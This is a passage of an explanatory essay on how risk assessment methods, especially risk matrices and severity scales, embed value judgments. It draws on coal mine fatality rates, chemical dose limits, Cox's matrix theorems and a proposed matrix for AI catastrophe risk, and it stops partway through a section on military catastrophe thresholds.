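# Value judgments inside risk assessment methods, and what they mean for AI catastrophe thresholds

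## What is the difference between a method for assessing risk and an acceptable level of risk?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to allow it. Engineers assess chemical plants and aircraft, toxicologists assess food additives and air pollutants, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently begun to assess whether those systems could contribute to a catastrophe. A risk assessment needs both a method and an acceptable level of risk. The method is the set of rules assessors use to identify a risk, measure it, combine it with other risks and compare it with a limit. The acceptable level is that limit, or how much risk the decision-maker allows. The term in standards for a written limit is "risk acceptance criterion".

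International standards usually prescribe a method for assessing risk and leave the acceptable level to someone else. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, leaves it to the manufacturer, and a draft European standard on AI risk management requires acceptance criteria but sets no level. This division seems natural because specialists decide how to measure risk, while a regulator or company that must answer for the consequences decides how much is acceptable. Critics argue that the method already contains value judgments, which are choices that facts alone can't settle because they weigh some harms, people or errors against others. If the critics are right, the people who write the method have already partly decided which risks will be judged acceptable.

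### The terms in the standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, a general guideline for managing risks of any kind in any organisation, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards. In Guide 51, harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, a tank of chlorine is a hazard, and burns to a worker's lungs are a harm. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, expressed in numbers or in words such as "rare". Severity is how bad the harm would be.

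Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for the content, arguing that protecting human life is the main aim for the most capable AI systems. The choice matters because an organisation that measures risk against its own objectives counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that its objectives mention them.

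In both documents, risk assessment ends with risk evaluation, the step of comparing the estimated risk with the criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. The criteria come from an earlier stage, which Ziosi and colleagues call risk planning. They say that in this stage the organisation also decides which kinds of impact to emphasise, which outsiders to consult and which tools to use. An organisation that follows this sequence therefore sets its acceptable level of risk and much of its method together, before it analyses any risks.

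### The Red Book

American regulators use "risk assessment" in a narrower sense, which goes back to the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. It followed a decade of disputes over chemicals that cause cancer. Laboratories were finding more of them, at lower and lower concentrations, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not first shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. The following year Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies assessed risk. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the Red Book committee had to consider a proposal for a central scientific body that would do the assessments for every agency, so that policy-makers would have less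 chance to bend the results towards a decision they had already made. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), shared the worry. *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), published in Regulation, quotes him as saying in 1983 that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only".

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how the response varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people are exposed to, and combine these findings in a "risk characterization", a statement of how likely the harm is in the exposed population. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials consider the result along with the law, the cost and the technical options, and decide what to do. So the Red Book excludes the comparison with a limit from risk assessment, although ISO 31000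 includes it.

The committee wanted agencies to keep the two activities conceptually distinct, but it rejected the central scientific body and called physical separation inadvisable. A purely scientific assessment was difficult partly because, at some points in the four steps, assessors have to infer something that the data do not show. The committee identified these points and set out "inference options" for each, which the National Academies describe as scientifically plausible options among which an assessor must choose. For example, assessors using results from animals on high doses to estimate the risk to people on low doses might assume that any dose of a carcinogen adds some risk, or that doses below a threshold add none. Where the evidence could not settle the choice, the committee called it a science-policy choice, which it distinguished from the policy choices of the officials who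 make the final decision.

Its remedy was to have agencies write the choices down in advance as default options, and to allow departures when data on a particular substance justified them. EPA did so in 1986. One of its defaults told assessors to extrapolate to low doses with a procedure that assumes no safe threshold, unless adequate evidence supported a different procedure. The National Research Council observed that this puts the burden of persuasion on anyone who wants a different model. Written defaults make it harder to adjust assumptions case by case to get a preferred answer. The judgments still have to be made, but whoever drafts the guidelines makes them in advance.

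### Two death rates for the same mines

Assessing risk can require a value judgment even when the data are good, not only when they are lacking, as in the choice of a model for low doses. One example, from the risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, became well known through the psychologist Paul Slovic. His paper *The Risk Game* reports that between 1950 and 1970 American coal mines became much less risky when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier when measured by deaths per employee.

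We can check this against official figures. The numbers of deaths and miners below come from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the tonnage comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. The two rates are deaths divided by tonnage and deaths divided by the number of miners.

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Coal (million short tons) | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per thousand miners |
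|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 560.4 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 1955 | 260,089 | 420 | 490.8 | 0.86 | 1.61 |
| 1960 | 189,679 | 325 | 434.3 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 1965 | 148,734 | 259 | 527.0 | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| 1970 | 144,480 | 260 | 612.7 | 0.42 | 1.80 |

The death rate per ton fell by 63%, while the rate per miner rose by 35%, which is more than Slovic's "marginally". But the rate per miner varies a lot from year to year. It was 1.78 per thousand in 1951 and 1.27 in 1971, so comparing those two years would show a fall. Averaging the three years around each end gives 1.43 and 1.53, a rise of about 7%, which "marginally" describes well enough. It is safe to conclude that the death rate per miner did not improve as the rate per ton did.

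The gap arose because machines let miners produce more coal per hour. Output per employee hour rose from 0.76 tons in 1950 to 2.30 in 1970, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Mining Productivity, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, so mining each ton exposed fewer people to danger for less time. A third possible denominator is hours worked, which can be estimated by dividing tonnage by hourly output. By that measure, the death rate rose about 12%, from roughly 0.87 per million hours in 1950 to 0.98 in 1970.

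None of these rates is wrong. Slovic suggests that deaths per ton suit a national point of view, given that the country needs a certain amount of coal, and that a labour leader will care more about deaths per thousand people employed. Silverman (1927), in *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in a labour magazine, had already accused statisticians of reckoning mine deaths by tonnage to hide the slaughter. The charge was partisan, and the article is poor evidence of anyone's motives, but it shows that people on the labour side of the industry thought the choice of denominator mattered to them decades before risk analysts wrote about it.

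Even counting deaths involves a similar choice. A plain count gives the deaths of old and young people equal weight, while a measure of lost life expectancy gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Slovic adds that equal weighting is also a value judgment.

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic (1999) concluded from examples like these that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution to the problem, and that defining risk is "an exercise in power". He also holds that no "real" or "objective" risk exists apart from human minds and cultures. The coal figures do not require conclusions this strong. Both death rates are facts about the world, and a labour leader and a mine owner could agree on every number in the table. But the numbers do not determine which of the two rates the limit should apply to.

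### Three different claims

Critics who say methods contain value judgments may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The method used to assess a risk can change whether the risk is judged acceptable, even when the acceptable level stays fixed. After a 1987 court ruling, the EPA adopted a presumption in its air pollution rules that a lifetime excess cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person is acceptable, with the aim of keeping the risk to one in a million or less for as many people as possible. Suppose a high dose of a hypothetical chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of laboratory animals, and a factory's most exposed neighbour receives one five-hundredth of that dose. Whether the factory passes depends on how the method extrapolates from the high dose to the low one. If risk is taken to be proportional to dose, the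 neighbour's risk is 2 in 10,000 and the factory fails. If risk is taken to be proportional to the square of the dose, the neighbour's risk is 4 in 10 million and the factory meets even the stricter figure.

Another claim is that a method can make some acceptable levels of risk impossible to state. In the early 1950s, O. G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman of the Food and Drug Administration proposed a way to set safe daily intakes for pesticide residues and food additives. Toxicologists find the highest dose that has no effect on the most sensitive animals and divide it by 100, using a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than average. The resulting dose carries "reasonable certainty of no harm", but the National Research Council notes that nobody tried to estimate the probability of harm. Because the method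 yields a dose and no probability, an official could not use it to state a limit of one in a million on the risk from an additive.

A method's defaults can become the acceptable level of risk when nobody sets one, and this matters most for new fields. OSHA's benzene standard rested on a policy of cutting workplace carcinogens as far as technology allowed. The agency had not said how much cancer risk was acceptable for workers, so in practice the available control equipment determined the level. In 1980 the Supreme Court objected, in effect, that OSHA first had to find a significant risk. The 1987 ruling against EPA similarly required the agency to decide what was "safe" before it considered feasibility.

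The safe daily intake has a less visible default of the same kind, because the dose with no observed effect depends on how many animals the laboratory used. An effect that occurs in one animal in a hundred has an 18% chance of appearing at least once among 20 animals and an 87% chance among 200. A smaller study tends to miss more effects, which leads to a higher "safe" dose and a higher permitted intake, even though nobody chose to tolerate more harm.

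### Could the level undo the method?

People who defend the usual division of labour have a good answer to the mildest of these claims. If one method makes every risk look ten times smaller than another does, the regulator can make the limit ten times stricter, and the same activities will pass. The choice of method is then like the choice between miles and kilometres. This answer works only when changing the limit can undo the choice of method, which has to be checked for each choice separately.

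Some differences between methods can be offset by changing the limit. For example, one method might report the chance of an accident per year and another the chance per decade. If the chance is the same every year, a limit of one in 10,000 a year becomes one in 1,000 a decade. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because an accident can happen in more than one of the ten years, but the conversion still works.) EPA's lifetime limit of one in 10,000 becomes about 1.4 in a million a year over a seventy-year life, if the risk is spread evenly. These conversions are possible because both methods rank all activities in the same order, from least to most risky, so a regulator can match any limit under one method with a limit under the other. If two methods rank activities differently, some limits under one have no equivalent under the other.

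In coal mining, adjusting the limit cannot always make up for a change in how risk is measured. Mines had a lower death rate per ton in 1970 than in 1950, but a higher death rate per miner. A limit of 1.5 deaths per thousand miners would therefore pass the mines of 1950 and fail those of 1970. No single limit in deaths per million tons can do that, because any limit high enough to pass the 1950 mines also passes the 1970 mines. A regulator could instead use the tonnage per miner to set a new limit each year, 1.29 deaths per million tons in 1950 and 0.35 in 1970. But surface mines produced 4.53 tons per employee hour in 1970 and underground mines 1.72, so a regulator concerned with risk to the individual would also need separate limits for each type of mine. These adjustments would turn the limit per ton into a limit per worker, which means the regulator would have replaced the method.

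The invented chemical is a mixed case. If the regulator deals only with that substance, it can use either curve to allow whatever dose it wants by choosing the matching risk limit, because both curves rise with the dose. But regulators often deal with many substances. Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants in 1990. When a single limit covers several substances, the choice of curve can change which ones count as riskier. Suppose a second chemical gives tumours to an extra 1% of animals at the test dose, and people are exposed to a hundredth of that dose. On the straight line its risk is 1 in 10,000, half that of the first chemical. On the squared curve its risk is 1 in a million, more than twice that of the first.

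Severity categories, the bands of harm within which a method treats all outcomes as equally bad, can further limit a regulator's choice of acceptable risk. Suppose a method's top category, "catastrophic", covers any event that kills fifty people or more, and the regulator allows such events a probability of one in 10,000 a year. That limit allows an average of 0.005 deaths a year from an accident that kills fifty people, but 800,000 from an event that kills all eight billion humans. A regulator who finds the second figure intolerable can tighten the limit to one in a billion, but every factory that might have a fifty-death accident would then have to meet it too. The regulator cannot set a separate limit for each case, as with coal, because both appear in the assessment only as "catastrophic". Separating them would take another category, and adding one means changing the method.

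## How does a risk matrix decide which risks are acceptable?

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood as rows, bands of severity as columns, and a rating or colour in each cell. An assessor rates an event by finding the cell that matches how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments, armed forces and oil companies use matrices, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits them. The colours are usually those of traffic lights. In the oil industry, green means "acceptable", yellow means that the company should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and red means "unacceptable, mitigation required", according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a research summary in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Whoever colours the cells therefore decides which risks the organisation will accept, often before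 anyone has identified a particular risk.

### Colouring a small matrix

Suppose a company that runs chemical plants rates its possible accidents on a risk matrix. It divides yearly likelihood into three bands, each ten times as likely as the one below, and divides the number of deaths in the same way. Multiplying the two bands' lower limits, then their upper limits, gives the range of expected deaths per year (the average over many years) in each cell.

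| Chance per year | 1 to 10 deaths | 10 to 100 deaths | 100 to 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |

So far the table only sorts accidents into groups. To use it for decisions, the company has to choose an acceptable level of risk and colour the cells accordingly. Suppose it will accept up to 0.1 expected deaths a year from any one type of accident. The three cells at the bottom left never exceed that figure, so they can be green, and the three at the top right never fall below it, so they can be red. But the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right each cover risks from 0.01 to 1. If the company colours them green, it accepts some accidents with up to ten times the risk it meant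 to allow, and if it colours them red, it rejects some with as little as a tenth of that risk. If it colours them yellow, it postpones the decision, and whoever later handles those cases sets the actual limit.

Choosing a different limit does not solve the problem, because any limit between 0.0001 and 100 expected deaths falls inside the range of at least one cell. On a graph with probability on the vertical axis and consequence on the horizontal axis, the points where expected harm equals the limit form a curve that slopes down to the right, since a more severe event must be less likely to carry the same risk. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curve can't follow their edges and instead cuts through some of them, leaving risks both above and below the limit in the same cell.

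Narrower bands reduce the spread of risks within a cell. If each band covers a factor of two instead of ten, the risks in a cell differ by at most a factor of four instead of a hundred. But an assessor who can place accidents in such narrow bands has nearly estimated their likelihood and severity already, and has less need for a matrix.

### What consistent colours require

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how closely the colours of a risk matrix can match a ranking by probability times consequence. He proposed three rules. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proofs, with probability and consequence each scaled from 0 to 1.

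Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness requires a risk to pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red as its probability and consequence both gradually rise. Consistent colouring would ideally give equal risks equal colours, but no grid can fully achieve that, so Cox requires it only for red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green.

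These rules leave little freedom in colouring a matrix. Red and green cells can't share an edge, because a curve of equal risk would cross that edge at a slant, and some green points above the curve would carry more risk than some red points below it. No cell in the bottom row can be red either. That row starts at a probability of zero, so every cell in it contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some risks in the green corner. The same argument rules out red in the left column. A three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one permitted colouring: green along the whole left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the other three. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells at the top right.

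Even the colouring that Cox's rules permit can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. If the bands divide each scale into equal thirds, an event with a consequence of 0.99 and a probability of 0.33 is green, although its expected harm is about 0.33. An event with a probability and a consequence of 0.34 is yellow, although its expected harm is only about 0.12. The company would accept the first risk and monitor the second, which is little more than a third as large. Cox's rules prevent this error between red and green, but not in comparisons with yellow.

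The rules also restrict the acceptable level. If each scale is divided into equal thirds, green cells contain risks of up to 0.33 and the red cell starts at 0.44. An official who wants nothing above 0.2 to be green can't just change a number, and recolouring the cells would break the rules. The official has to change the method by moving the edges of the bands, for example to 0.2 and 0.45 on each scale.

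The curves slope downwards and cut through the rectangles as long as a low enough probability can make up for a greater severity. This also holds for the different curves that someone might draw if they thought that multiplying probability by consequence is itself a value judgment, and that a rare disaster is worse than its expected harm suggests.

Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The permitted three-by-three colouring shows why the figure is so low. It guarantees the right order only when one hazard is in the red cell and the other is in one of the five green cells, which would happen for about 12% of pairs if hazards were spread evenly over the matrix. Many of the other pairs share a colour, so the matrix cannot rank them, and the colours may give the wrong order for the rest.

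### A matrix that gets every comparison wrong

Cox found that if severe events tend to be rare and minor events common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. His example is a matrix with two rows and two columns, which divides both probability and consequence at 0.5. Risks below 0.5 on both scales are low, risks above 0.5 on both are high, and the rest are medium. Every risk the organisation faces in this example lies on the line where consequence equals 0.75 minus probability.

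| Probability | Consequence | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Risks on this line get a low rating when their probability is between 0.25 and 0.50. Their expected harm is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 at both ends of that range, higher between them, and lower everywhere else on the line. So every medium risk is smaller than every low one. A manager who used the matrix to decide which of two differently rated risks to deal with first would always pick the smaller one, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would pick the larger one half the time.

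Moving the limit does not help either. A manager who accepts only risks rated "low" accepts the largest risks on the line and rejects the smallest. One who also accepts risks rated "medium" accepts every risk on the line. To accept the small risks and reject the large ones, the manager would have to treat "medium" as better than "low".

How well the matrix sorts risks depends on which risks the organisation faces. If every risk's probability equalled its consequence, the same matrix would sort them perfectly, rating risks below 0.25 low and those above it high. Real sets of risks rarely lie on a single line, so Cox's example is extreme. Still, Eight to Late points out that many organisations face a mix of common, minor problems and rare, serious ones. Safety work tends to produce that pattern because organisations try hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

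### Choosing a column when the harm is uncertain

The examples so far assume that an assessor knows how much harm an event would do. Usually the harm is uncertain, and Cox argues that nobody can then assign the event to a severity category objectively. The choice of category depends on the assessor's attitude to risk, meaning how much extra weight they give to the chance of a very bad outcome.

Suppose an explosion at one of the chemical plants would have a 90% chance of killing three people and a 10% chance of reaching a nearby school and killing 273. On average it would kill 30. In the company's matrix, the most likely outcome belongs in the first column, the average in the second and the worst case in the third. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 200 a year, an assessor who uses the most likely outcome will put it in a cell that the company coloured green, and one who uses the worst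 case will put it in a red cell, even if they agree on all these facts. An assessor who thinks this gamble is exactly as bad as 30 certain deaths will use the average. One who would accept more than 30 certain deaths to avoid the chance of 273 has a reason to choose the third column.

Organisations often settle this with a written convention. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, rates the "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it also builds an attitude to risk into the instructions, and assessors still have some discretion over what counts as "reasonable".

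### Thirty petroleum papers

Cox's results are mathematical, so they do not show how often organisations make these mistakes. In the research that JPT summarises, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for them in the petroleum industry. They searched a library of the industry's papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept those published from 2000 onwards that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, then removed repeated examples, which left 30 papers.

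Most of the 30 matrices had inconsistently coloured cells. For example, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. The top severity category was also too broad. A typical matrix might put a $20 million loss in the same band as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP.

They also found that the ranking can depend on whether high or low scores stand for high risk, which should make no difference. Five of the 30 papers gave the lowest scores to the likeliest and most serious events, and the other 25 did the opposite. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. If 5 is the worst score, a frequent small leak scores 5 × 1 = 5 and an occasional larger leak scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the larger leak comes first. If 1 is the worst score, the small leak scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the larger one 3 × 4 = 12. The lowest product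 now has priority, so the small leak comes first. Adding the scores would prevent this reversal, but it would put the small leak first on both scales, so the choice between adding and multiplying also affects the order.

The scores cause trouble because they are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, finds that guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority mistakenly treats ranks as quantities, since its scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

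Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel then varied the width of the bands to see whether any set of bands gave a stable ranking. The ranking depended on the width except where consequence scores ran upwards, and a small change in width could greatly reorder the risks. They knew of no scientific method for choosing the bands, and many practitioners simply use the ones in their company's manual.

All 30 papers presented matrices as best practice, so the errors are in examples that other engineers were meant to follow, though the papers are not a random sample of what companies do. The researchers also looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, and found none.

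### The case for matrices

People who defend matrices mostly accept the mathematics and dispute its importance. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that a matrix helps a workshop stay on track, produce timely results and present complicated information concisely. It also prompts discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He considers the findings of Cox and other critics mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it does not show how it performs in practice. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug.

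This defence is reasonable when people use a matrix to start a conversation, but weaker when a rule attaches consequences to the colours. According to JPT, most companies have a policy that every outcome in the red area is unacceptable and must be reduced. Under such a policy, discussion can influence which cell a risk goes into, but the cell's colour then determines the decision.

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) calls matrices "simple but valuable" and suggests drawing a line across them to show how much risk the organisation tolerates. This improves the matrix by making the acceptable level visible. But if assessors record only which cell a risk belongs to, they can't use the line to decide what to do with risks in the cells it crosses.

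In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to repair the method for weather services, which use matrices to decide when to warn the public. They say that matrices can lead to perverse warnings and that forecasters have lacked an objective way to check the results afterwards. They propose a framework meant to address both problems.

### How people read matrices

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether matrices help people understand risks. They recruited a total of 2,699 members of the British public, matched to the population by age and sex, and showed them invented flood risks.

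In the first experiment, 1,426 participants saw either a paragraph of text or one of three matrices. The first matrix had ordinary rectangular cells, the second had square cells, and the third had cells that grew larger towards the top right, to remind readers that each band covered much bigger values than the last. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more. The average score was 7.60 with the ordinary matrix, 7.20 with the square cells, 7.75 with the growing cells and 7.21 with the text. Only participants who saw the growing cells scored significantly higher than those who read the text, and the difference was small.

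The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels on the scales. Each band in the matrix represented values five times as large as the one below. Some participants saw the bands numbered with the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The experimenters told both groups about the factor of five. The average score was 7.61 out of 18 with the usual labels and 10.39 with the new ones. People could read the answers to some questions directly from the new labels, which could explain part of the gain, but most of the gain remained when the researchers left those questions out.

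So the ordinary numbering makes a matrix harder to understand, apparently because readers forget how steeply the scale rises. Someone who sees bands numbered 1 and 5 may think the top band is five times as likely as the bottom one, when it is 625 times as likely. The UK government later switched to the shape with growing cells for its 2020 National Risk Register, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research centre that ran the experiments.

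These experiments provide limited evidence about professional decisions. Most participants had no experience with matrices, and those who did performed comparatively well with the ordinary design. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, so the experiments barely tested the main advantage that defenders of matrices claim, which is displaying many risks at once. Participants also did not have to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

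In randomised studies, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023, *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*) found preliminary evidence that people prefer to move a risk across a colour boundary even when another way of reducing it would do more good. They did not find the effect consistently across levels of impact. If the effect is real, colouring a matrix affects where an organisation spends money on safety, because a small improvement that turns a red risk yellow will look better than a large one that leaves it red.

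The format can also change the ratings that professionals give. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, a healthcare survey, staff rated the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a method that let them mark a range on each scale to show their uncertainty. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities. This does not show which was more accurate, but an organisation that switched methods and kept the same limit on acceptable risk could end up accepting different risks.

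### A matrix for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace and offers a matrix for the most serious harms from AI. The matrix has nine levels of likelihood and six of severity, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and each cell contains a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues intend decision-makers to consider these levels together with other evidence and acceptance criteria, so the table does not set an acceptable level.

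If the matrix measured expected harm, cells with the same expected harm would get the same level. The table below tests this by multiplying the lowest probability and the lowest number of deaths in each cell. The authors also describe severity in terms of money, jobs and other harms, but deaths are the easiest to compare. (The entry for jobs falls from 12 million at the fourth level of severity to 15,000 at the fifth, which must be a misprint.)

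| Probability at least | Deaths at least | Expected deaths at least | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 million | 5,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 350 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 500 million | 5 | 6 |

Equal expected harm does not always get an equal rating. The first two rows differ by one level, and the row with the higher level has slightly fewer expected deaths. That pair is weak evidence, because each cell covers a wide range and the scenarios in the first cell might usually be worse than its minimum. The third and fourth rows show the problem more clearly. A one-in-ten chance of 700 deaths gets a 7, and a one-in-10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths gets a 6, although the second involves five times as many expected deaths. Those figures are the minimums for each cell. The gap is wider at the maximums,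 which are 40,000 expected deaths for the first cell and 500,000 for the second.

The mismatch comes from the width of the bands. Moving up one row multiplies the probability by ten and usually adds one level. Moving right one column multiplies the minimum number of deaths by 20 to about 140, but usually adds only one or two levels. So an increase in deaths often raises the risk level less than a similar proportional increase in probability does.

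The last row is an exception, because it gives a one-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths the same 6 as the cell above it, even though the expected deaths are 70 times lower. This extra weight may be sensible. It suits someone who believes the collapse of civilisation would be much worse than the deaths alone, but not someone who thinks every expected death should count equally. The scoring builds in an answer to this question before anyone sets an acceptable level of risk.

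A regulator who uses the table can't correct these judgments by choosing a different limit. If the regulator treats 7 and above as unacceptable, it rejects a one-in-ten chance of 700 deaths but accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of 3.5 million. With a limit of 6 it rejects both risks, and with a limit of 8 it accepts both. No limit lets it accept the first risk and reject the second.

The matrix also has a gap between its two lowest-probability rows. The lowest covers probabilities of one in a trillion or less, illustrated with things that are provably impossible, and every cell in it gets a 0, including the one for global catastrophe. The row above stops at one in 100 million and gives global catastrophe a 6. A 0 is easy to defend for something that can't happen, but an assessor who puts the chance of 500 million deaths at one in a billion has to round up to a 6 or down to a 0.

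Bands also make it harder to convert a yearly limit into one for a longer period, which is simple with numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors choose the period, giving one year and five years as examples. An event with a 3% chance each year has a 14% chance over five years, which moves it up a row, but one with a 1.5% chance each year has a 7% chance over five years and stays in the same row. No single change to the limit can compensate, because the longer period raises the ratings of only some risks.

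### Replacing the matrix with numbers

Critics often conclude that organisations should replace matrices with fully numerical estimates of risk. Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems with matrices in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and argues for this change. In the method he recommends, assessors estimate a plausible range for each factor, such as how often an accident happens and how much it costs. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, picking random values from those ranges many thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. The organisation compares this curve with the losses it is willing to risk.

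Krisper repeats an example from Cox to show how calculation can correct a risk rating. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably fall in the highest band for frequency, and the second would get the higher rating because each leak is bigger. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Adding up the fuel ranks the machines correctly if the total is what matters. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time without lasting damage, the single large leak might be worse, so someone has to choose what to measure before calculating.

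Another of Krisper's examples comes from ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars. Assessors can rate drivers' exposure to a dangerous situation by how often it occurs or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and the two methods can give entirely different scores. Krisper says that in a borderline case, a small change in the score can lower the car's safety requirement by one class and halve the cost of development. Here too, a numerical scale would remove the vague boundaries between categories, but engineers would still have to decide which kind of exposure counts.

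The usual objection to numerical estimates is that there isn't enough data. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for new and very unlikely harms from AI, assessors should estimate orders of magnitude rather than precise probabilities. Krisper would reply that a quantitative estimate can be a wide range. An assessor can do both by using broad bands for the inputs and reporting the result as a range, such as 70 to 40,000 expected deaths, instead of converting it into a score of 7. The range is less convenient, but it shows decision-makers how little the assessor knows and doesn't commit them to the weights in someone else's table.

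Researchers have begun to build numerical models of this kind for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues cite *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), which, according to its title, uses expert judgment to turn AI systems' test scores into estimates of risk. In a model of cyberattacks, for example, suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If experts think that a new AI system would let each group attempt 15 attacks a year and succeed in 10% of them, the expected loss rises to $600 million, so the system adds $400 million a year.

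A model like this removes the choices that come with bands, scores and colours. Nobody has to decide whether to add or multiply ranks, and a loss twice as large counts twice as much. An official can set the limit on expected loss at any value, including one that would fall inside a single cell of a matrix. Critics can also challenge each estimate separately, such as the 10% success rate, which is harder when an assessor has only written "likely".

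The model includes only the attacks that its builders thought of, and Krisper admits that missing factors are a problem for quantitative methods too. The builders also have to decide which harms to count. If some of the victims are hospitals, a model that measures only financial losses will leave out patients who die because their treatment was delayed.

Quantitative rules also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose that the same AI system would also create a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack on the power grid that costs $400 billion. The expected cost is $400 million a year, the same as for the extra ransomware. A limit on expected losses would treat the two risks as equally acceptable. A rule that allows no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion or more in a single attack would accept the risk from ransomware but reject the risk to the grid. Both rules are fully quantitative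 and can use the same model.

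## Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Whether assessors use a matrix or a simulation, someone has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to matter. A severity scale does this by sorting harms into levels. Whoever writes the scale chooses which harms count, which different kinds of harm share a level (such as a death and a wrecked aircraft), and where the top level begins. The top level is usually called "catastrophic", which in current documents can mean anything from one death to more than a million.

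### From one death to a million

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for the safety of weapons and other equipment, sets the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant, irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The next category down, "critical", includes injuries that hospitalize at least three people and losses of $1 million to $10 million. These figures come from the 2012 text, but AcqNotes, a website about military procurement, dates the current version to September 2023.

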